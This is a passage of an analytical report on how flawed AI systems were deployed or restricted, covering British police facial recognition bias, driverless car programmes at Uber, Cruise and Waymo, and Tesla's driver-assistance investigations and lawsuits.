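Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database, according to the Home Office. This is a steep increase from 2018 to 2024, when they ran little more than half a million in total. They use Cognitec software, which the government updated in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the government's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before the update. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men and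 results that varied between racial groups, so the Home Office knew about unequal errors by 2022.

The Home Office then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to run fuller tests. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Its documents say that under the higher threshold "a once effective tactic" returned results of limited benefit.

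When the laboratory's results came out in December 2025, they showed how unequal the errors could be. At a low setting, the software returned a wrong person in the following shares of searches for people who weren't in the database:

| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
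| Black women | 9.9% |

If police searched at that setting for people who weren't in the database, the software would wrongly suggest a match for about 99 in every 1,000 Black women and fewer than one in every 1,000 white people. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say what threshold the police now use, so the rates in daily use may be lower.

The police had a stronger case for the reversal than the headlines suggested. The share of searches that returned a candidate fell from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month leaves about 10,500 more searches each month with no candidate. If false matches were as rare in daily use as in the laboratory, they can't explain most of that fall, and the police must have lost thousands of correct leads. If blurry camera pictures produce many more false matches than the laboratory's photographs did, the loss was smaller. The published accounts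 don't show how many of the missing candidates were the right person. The council could have found out by checking a sample before it changed the threshold back.

The government argued that people catch the errors. A trained operator has to check each possible match, then an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place, and the police reissued their training and guidance. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. That is a better record than American police have, but the forces were reporting on themselves, and nobody counted how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

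The policy counts as *restricted* for about a month and then as *ignored*, apart from the human checks that already existed. This comes close to directly refuting the strong version of the natural brake, because the police restricted a flawed system, found that the restriction made it much less useful, and removed the restriction while the flaw remained. The public heard nothing for more than a year. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, responded to the published findings by asking for relevant research to be released promptly.

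The government chose a program from the French company Idemia as the permanent replacement, and the laboratory found settings at which it searched accurately without significant differences between groups, according to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025). The government planned to test the new program in police work in early 2026 and bring it into operation that year, and it kept the Cognitec software running in the meantime. The American standards institute had reported in 2019 that some programs had no detectable gap, so a buyer could have known that better software existed about seven years before the planned replacement. The government also asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the flaw had affected anyone, with work due to start by March 2026.

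### Cameras in the street

Live facial recognition, which had failed in Tampa and in the airports, returned in Britain with better software but was at first hardly more reliable. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Fussey and Murray (2019), of the University of Essex, observed six trials by London's Metropolitan Police and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Both forces continued their trials, so both cases count as *ignored*.

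Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court for scanning his face. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased. The force stopped using it, and it and the Metropolitan Police commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 the laboratory reported that NEC's software produced more false alerts for Black people at low thresholds, but that the differences were not statistically significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above. It recommended a threshold of at least 0.6, and the Metropolitan Police later chose 0.64.

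The same laboratory found a similar flaw in two police systems, and a higher threshold reduced it in both. The police kept the higher threshold for live cameras but dropped it for database searches after a month. A court had already ruled against the police's use of live cameras, and the police publish figures for each live deployment. A false alert from a live camera also sends officers to stop an innocent person in public, whereas a database operator dismisses a false match on a screen. The higher threshold was probably also less of a drawback for live cameras, because they compare each passer-by with a watchlist of thousands rather than with 19 million photographs.

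Live cameras in Britain therefore count as *restricted* for the period since the tests. They have also become much more useful, and the Metropolitan Police credited them with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The remaining errors still harm some people. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, sued the force after a false alert in London. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

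By November 2026, British police were using facial recognition in more places. Merseyside Police planned to introduce live cameras in Liverpool with government money, and the Metropolitan Police had given phone-based facial recognition to 100 officers in a pilot, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). Officers can use these phones to photograph someone in the street and check their identity without taking them to a police station. This could prevent unnecessary arrests, but officers may have to judge a match on the spot, without a trained operator reviewing it first.

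American police have mostly avoided live facial recognition, with at least one large exception. After New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022, a private camera network began sending officers automatic alerts when it detected people on a watchlist, although the city's ordinance allowed searches only for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025, about two years after they started, while The Washington Post was investigating them.

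## Driverless cars: permits, deaths and delays, 2009 to 2026

Companies developing driverless cars mostly waited to put them into service, whereas British and American police kept using face-search software they knew to be flawed. Google began work on a driverless car in 2009, and in September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened the first service to offer the public rides without a driver around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

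Other companies missed their dates too:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all its rides in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, at night and in part of the city |

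The driverless car companies had billions of dollars to spend and were racing each other, so their delay is probably the strongest evidence that unreliable AI systems get kept out of high-stakes uses.

### Rare situations and the miles needed to prove safety

By 2015 a self-driving car could handle most of an ordinary trip. The trouble came from the many kinds of rare situations, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose a car meets something unusual every 1,000 miles and handles it correctly 99% of the time, so that it fails once every 100,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, so if every failure led to a crash, the car would crash about five times as often as they do. An alert person at the wheel would keep most of those failures from doing harm.

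It is also very hard to prove that a car is safe enough, because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Call that rate per mile *F*. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a chance of (1 − *F*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than that, its owner needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

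*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A driverless fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same tests would take fewer miles. A fleet would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than the human rate, or 161 million to show a 20% improvement.

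This is a problem for the claim that AI systems get consequential work only after proving reliable. A company would have to put a very large number of cars on the road before test driving could show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Simulations and closed-track tests help, but Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain regardless. They recommended pilot projects with rules that change as evidence comes in.

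Waiting also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that driverless cars in wide use would drive more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that if a car that wasn't ready crashed, the backlash could stop the whole industry.

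### Uber and the death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber, the ride-hailing company, began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. A week later the state cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the company sent them by truck to Arizona, which required no permit.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious crashes, reconstructed what the software did. The times in this table come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

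| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then unknown, several times over | Will stay still, or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Will stay still, then ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
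| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; hold off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sound an alarm and plan to slow down gently |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber almost certainly knew that people do this. It trained its operators on a closed course to watch for such pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

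Uber had also given up several safeguards that could have made up for the software's weakness:

- *Volvo's own emergency braking.* The car came with a system that brakes for pedestrians, but Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
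- *Immediate braking.* After detecting an emergency, Uber's software waited one second before braking, because the company worried about false alarms. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, without trying to soften the impact.
- *A second operator.* Until the autumn of 2017 two people rode in each car. Uber then reduced this to one, which let it run more cars.

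That left one operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings. It was also public knowledge that people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. In the same autumn that Uber removed the second operator, Waymo's chief executive told reporters that Google had dropped a highway driving aid after employees testing it stopped watching the road, including one who fell asleep.

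Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, had also emailed a warning to executives and lawyers five days before the crash, according to the technology news site The Information. He wrote that the cars were often in accidents and that the company had not properly vetted or trained some operators. A company reading only the formal crash record could easily have underestimated the danger, because in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents it listed over 18 months, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

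The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against inattention. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight.

Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's right to test a week later. By September, Uber's engineers had software that, in the company's own simulation, recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and avoided the collision. They had also found that they could keep Volvo's braking on by changing the frequency of their radars. So once Uber decided to fix the problems that led to Herzberg's death, it could fix at least some of them within a few months. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at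 no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. Two years later it handed the division to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the buyer.

Uber's road tests count as *ignored* until the crash in March 2018, *withdrawn after harm* from then until December 2018, and *restricted* after that. Uber never opened its driverless taxi service, so that use counts as permanently *delayed*.

### Cruise

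Cruise, owned by General Motors, did run cars without a driver. In August 2023, one of the two California agencies that license driverless taxis allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department had complained that the cars obstructed its crews. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the other agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

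On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over as it would after a minor accident. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the Department of Motor Vehicles and other officials the next day. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, according to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff tried to show a video of the whole event, but had trouble with the internet connection and never mentioned the dragging aloud. A written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, left it out too. The California department learned of it from another agency. On October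 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

Two days later Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in Arizona and Texas, where no state agency had ordered it to. The chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. It never carried passengers without a driver again. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the taxi business when it stopped funding it in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

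In November 2023 The Intercept, a news site, published extracts from internal documents showing that Cruise knew before the accident that its cars had trouble recognizing children and large holes in the road. In one test, a car detected a dummy the size of a toddler and still hit it with a mirror. Cruise, which had kept the cars in service despite these problems, replied that children's safety was its highest priority. The problems didn't cause the woman's injuries in October, and nothing published suggests that Cruise knew its software might make a car drag somebody.

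Cruise therefore counts as *ignored* for the flaws described in its own documents, except that its fleet was halved, and it counts as *withdrawn after harm* from October 2023. The concealment makes the second label harder to interpret. If Cruise had described the accident honestly, it might only have had to suspend service for a few weeks and update its software.

### Waymo's slow expansion

Waymo removed the driver in stages. In 2015 it let a blind man ride alone through Austin, Texas. In 2017 it began regular tests near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. It opened a paid service there in December 2018, but put employees back in the driver's seat for most rides. It took nearly two more years to open driverless rides to the public. It extended them to San Francisco in 2023 and Los Angeles in 2024.

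Growth has since been much faster. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the state's figures, it gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

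Waymo publishes comparisons of crash rates for its driverless cars and human drivers. Its researchers count the driverless crashes that the company reports to the federal regulator and divide by miles driven. They compare the result with an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions, adjusted for the types of road and vehicle and for crashes that people never report. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than the estimate for human drivers, and 55% fewer that were serious enough for a police report, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

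Insurance claims offer a check because the other party usually files them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected for human drivers. The advantage was nearly as large against people in new cars with modern safety features. Waymo staff took part in that study. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body funded by insurers, found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which is 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result was weaker in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).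 Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo said they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers (3.8 per million miles).

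That last figure is an estimate. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about a fifth as high, at 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. A large gap is to be expected, because city streets are more dangerous than the average American road and the two figures don't count quite the same thing. A moderate error in the human estimate would change the 82%, but the error would have to be enormous for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers. The insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer.

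Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison over 271 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about three at the national rate. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo car, in both cases after another vehicle had hit the Waymo. If both deaths count, Waymo would need about 580 million miles, by Kalra and Paddock's method, before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate is below the national one.

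### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after slowing down or stopping. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The federal regulator opened an investigation in October 2025. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading, and Waymo declined.

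Waymo said it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and it filed a formal recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). It was a software update, and the cars stayed in service.

The update doesn't seem to have solved the problem. On November 6, 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The regulator is investigating whether the fix was adequate and hasn't reached a conclusion yet. Waymo says it has had no citations involving school buses since March.

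None of this shows up in the crash comparisons. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, and passing a bus without hitting a child doesn't raise a fleet's crash rate. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still keep making the same dangerous mistake, because every car runs the same software.

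Waymo's service as a whole was *delayed* until 2020 and has been *restricted* since, because the company opens one city at a time and keeps its cars within set areas. The school bus flaw is closer to *ignored*, because Waymo kept its cars running near schools and entered new cities while the violations continued. That label is a little harsh, since the company did try to fix the flaw.

### What held the cars back

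The long wait before 2020 has at least three possible explanations. The cars may not have worked well enough without a driver, or companies may have feared being blamed for a crash, or being refused a permit or losing one.

Permits explain little of the delay. From 2015 Arizona let companies test cars with or without a person inside, without applying. In 2018 it began asking companies running empty cars for a written statement that they met a few basic conditions, but nobody checked these statements. If permits had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis would probably have appeared in Arizona within a year or two, but they took five. California gave Waymo a permit to test without a driver in October 2018, and Waymo still hadn't used it when the NTSB finished its report more than a year later. By January 2019 California had issued 62 permits for testing with a person at the wheel, but Waymo's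 was the only one for testing without a driver.

The technology was therefore the main cause of the delays. In 2017 Waymo's test drivers in California had to take over about once every 5,600 miles. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between takeovers in Arizona. The two companies counted takeovers differently, but even Waymo's figure was poor for a taxi with nobody to take over. These failures were also impossible to overlook, because a company that sent out empty cars too early would soon have had them blocking junctions and hitting things, much as airport guards in 2002 would have had a false alarm every half hour. Driverless cars can also misread road signs that somebody has deliberately altered, but this flaw appears only in an attack and is not known to have delayed any of the three companies.

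But poor technology doesn't keep a product off the road if somebody else is held responsible for its mistakes. Uber ran cars that needed constant help at 45 mph on public streets, because an operator was there to catch the errors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Tesla has sold driver assistance since 2015 on the understanding that the driver is responsible. When a company removes the driver, nearly all the blame for a crash falls on the company, which means its share *s* of the harm rises toward 1. Every one of these companies hesitated for years over removing the driver.

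Fear of blame did much more to make companies stop after an accident than to make them careful beforehand. Uber halted its tests a week before Arizona told it to, and Cruise stopped in two states that hadn't ordered it to. But both had gone ahead despite internal warnings until someone was killed or badly hurt. Waymo was more cautious beforehand, perhaps because it had started earliest and had a very rich parent company. With only three companies, it is hard to say whether Waymo's caution or Uber's haste was the exception.

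Permits mattered more once cars were in service. California approved Cruise's cars despite their flaws, but its power to revoke permits let it take them off the streets within weeks. The state also kept Uber's unlicensed cars out of San Francisco in 2016, but Uber moved them to Tempe. Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance partly in response to the Tempe crash. Applying for the state's approval was voluntary, and all six companies testing there applied because they valued it. Each had to send more information before the state was satisfied. Federal safety reports were also voluntary, but no official assessed them, and only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019.

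Strict rules did not keep driverless cars out of California for long either. By September 2026, Waymo had more than 2,100 cars there, over half its fleet, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). It had just over 500 in the Phoenix area, where Arizona required so little.

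## Driver assistance sold to the public, 2015 to 2026

While Waymo still had employees at the wheel of its test cars, Tesla was selling similar technology to the public. Its Autopilot, released in October 2015, steered, accelerated and braked, but the driver had to watch the road and remained responsible. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died.

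### The advice of 2017

The truck driver had failed to give way. The Tesla driver had enough time to see the truck and stop, but neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB found that Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, but not crossing traffic. Other carmakers' systems had the same limit at the time.

Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of crossings. The car had the map data to tell what kind of road it was on, but the software would run on any road with clear lane markings. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the driver's last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

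In September 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to stop their systems from running on roads they weren't designed for and to find a better way to check that the driver was paying attention. Teslas checked by sensing small turns of the steering wheel, which a driver can make without looking up. Both changes were possible at the time. Cadillac's 2018 model, for example, had a camera that tracked the position of the driver's head.

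The NTSB can only recommend changes, while NHTSA, the car safety regulator, can make carmakers fix defects. But according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the agency had closed its own investigation of 43,781 Teslas that January without finding a defect in the design. After the crash, Tesla made Autopilot warn inattentive drivers sooner, but it still let drivers use the system on unsuitable roads.

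Several of the other carmakers replied quickly (Jalopnik, *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?*), but Tesla had not responded after four years (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). By then Tesla was offering owners a trial version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also drives on city streets and, despite its name, needs an attentive driver. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that the company was offering FSD before it had fixed "the very design shortcomings" involved in fatal crashes in Florida and California (Insurance Journal, 2021).

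According to the latest update, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), five of the six carmakers had responded acceptably to the second request and one had not. The NTSB doesn't name that carmaker, but it is probably Tesla.

### Why drivers stop watching

Like Uber's road tests, driver assistance relies on a person to catch what the software misses. Psychologists had shown by 1993 that people in this role become complacent, and drivers have since done so many times. In 2018, a man in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, crashed and killed him.

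More reliable software can lead to more crashes if drivers pay less attention. Suppose the software fails once every 1,000 miles and an alert driver misses one failure in 1,000. The car will crash once every million miles. If the software improves to one failure every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one failure in 50, the car will crash once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

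The software also tends to fail in situations that leave a distracted driver little time to react. Besides crossing traffic, the systems have had trouble with stopped vehicles on fast roads, especially at night, and with low sun or fog. A driver may pass many moving cars without having to intervene, and then have a few seconds to notice a stopped one.

Owners often misjudge what their cars can do. In a survey of owners of three makes, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, depending on the make. Those who were more comfortable also did more things other than driving while at the wheel.

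Research on complacency was already more than 20 years old when Tesla released Autopilot, so inattention counts as a *known flaw* for the whole period, even though the survey and the Mountain View crash came later.

### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA opened a broader investigation of Autopilot in August 2021. It examined 956 crashes and found patterns in 467 of them, which InsideEVs lists by type:

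| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 13 fatal crashes and 54 injuries among the 467 crashes. Inattention is the obvious explanation for only the first group, which makes up 45% of the crashes. The third group has more to do with confusion over whether the car or the driver was steering. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected Autopilot to do more than it could, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

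On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. The fix was a remote software update. According to Teslarati, it added checks on the driver's attention, including on roads with crossings, and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossings, which the NTSB had asked Tesla to prevent more than six years earlier.

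NHTSA soon doubted that the fix was good enough. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into the recall and listed 20 crashes of updated cars, none with a reported injury (NHTSA). Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months don't prove much, since even a good fix wouldn't prevent every crash. NHTSA's early tests of the updated cars had also raised concerns, according to Quartz. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it.

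When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the United States still had no rule on how well a car must monitor its driver. In 2025 NHTSA had dropped a plan to make cars record more about what their driver assistance was doing. The European Union has required new models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction since 2024, and has required them in all new cars since July 2026.

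Autopilot therefore counts as *ignored* until December 2023 and as rather weakly *restricted* since then. It doesn't count as *withdrawn after harm* because Tesla never had to stop selling it.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

FSD has to handle traffic lights, junctions and pedestrians, which are rare or absent on the roads Autopilot was designed for. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating 2.4 million cars equipped with FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The investigation was still open in the spring of 2026, according to ArcaMax.

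NHTSA opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with FSD on, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story reposted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Incidents continued over the following year, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

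In June 2026 NHTSA also began looking into a crash in Harris County, Texas, where a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). He had a reason to blame the car, so his account alone isn't enough to establish what happened.

Tesla kept selling FSD throughout, so its label is *ignored*. Tesla has updated the software many times, though, and some updates may have fixed particular mistakes.

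### What Tesla's crash figures compare

Tesla's main defense is that its software makes driving safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. If this is even roughly right, keeping FSD off the road until it was perfect would lead to more deaths.

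But the figure compares drivers who use FSD with drivers who don't. When FSD makes a mistake and the driver corrects it in time, the trip counts as a success for FSD. So even if the comparison shows that FSD is safe with a driver supervising it, it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

The two groups also drive in different places. Suppose everyone has one major crash per million miles on city streets and one per three million on highways. A driver who does 40% of their miles in the city will have 0.6 crashes per million miles, and one who does 70% will have 0.8, a third more, although both drive equally well. FSD did 42% of its miles off highways by October 2026, up from 36% in Tesla's report of November 2025. With these made-up rates, road mix could produce at most a threefold gap, so it wouldn't fully explain a ninefold one.

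Other differences could account for more of the gap in crash rates. Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not FSD is on. Drivers can also turn FSD off when they don't trust it, for instance in heavy snow, so the hardest miles count as human driving.

A fairer test would compare the same models with and without the feature. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this for Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019 and found that cars that could also steer themselves crashed no less often than similar cars with only emergency braking and warnings. The institute concluded that such systems are conveniences rather than safety features. These systems were older and much simpler than FSD, so the result can't refute Tesla's claim, but it shows why the claim should be tested the same way.

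The raw crash counts are also weak evidence against Tesla. Between July 2021 and December 2025, carmakers had to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and no other maker reported more than 99. But Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other makers often don't hear about a crash. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened. Tesla, however, filed many of its reports months late, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

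Comparing Tesla's own figures over time avoids some of these difficulties. In the first nine months of 2026, Tesla cars using driver assistance had 950 crashes in which airbags deployed, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, according to Motorhead. Much of that increase must reflect heavier use. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven, which would be a bad sign even allowing for more city driving.

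### Who pays for a crash

The company's share of the harm, *s*, stays low when the driver remains responsible. When a Tesla on Autopilot hits somebody, the driver and the driver's insurer normally pay, and Tesla keeps the money from the sale. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023 and settled other cases.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot had dropped his phone and looked down for it. His car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury set compensation at $129 million and held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame,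 partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The company said it would appeal.

The jury therefore decided Tesla should pay about $243 million, almost twice the compensation for the harm. If every crash led to a verdict like this, *s* would be about 1.9 and Tesla would have a strong reason to restrict Autopilot. But most crashes never reach a jury. If one victim in ten won such a verdict and the rest got nothing from Tesla, *s* would average about 0.19. The verdict also came nearly ten years after Autopilot went on sale, so it can't have affected the original decision to sell it.

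Ford took more precautions while leaving the driver responsible. The hands-free version of its BlueCruise system works only on highways that Ford has approved, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. The NTSB had asked other carmakers to make two similar changes in 2017, so BlueCruise counts as *restricted* from the start.

Limiting a hands-free system to suitable roads removes the risk from crossing trucks but does little to keep drivers attentive. Within nine days in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using Ford's hands-free system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In the last five seconds before the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. Each glance reset the timer for the distraction alarm, so the system classified him as attentive. In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, speeding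 and probably holding her phone above the steering wheel, where the camera couldn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. Ford pointed out that one driver was drunk and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, according to Shepardson.

Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, which it began selling in Germany in 2022. The driver may look away from the road on certain motorways, and Mercedes says it is responsible if the system causes a crash. At first Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice meant traffic jams. International rules set the same limit at the time, so this was partly a gate rather than the company's own caution. But the rules have allowed 130 km/h since 2023, and Mercedes raised its limit only to 95 km/h about two years later. The label is again *restricted*. A company that expects to pay for the crashes has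 good reason to choose slow traffic, where crashes do less damage. Ford plans to introduce its own system that lets drivers look away in 2028.

### Tesla's robotaxis

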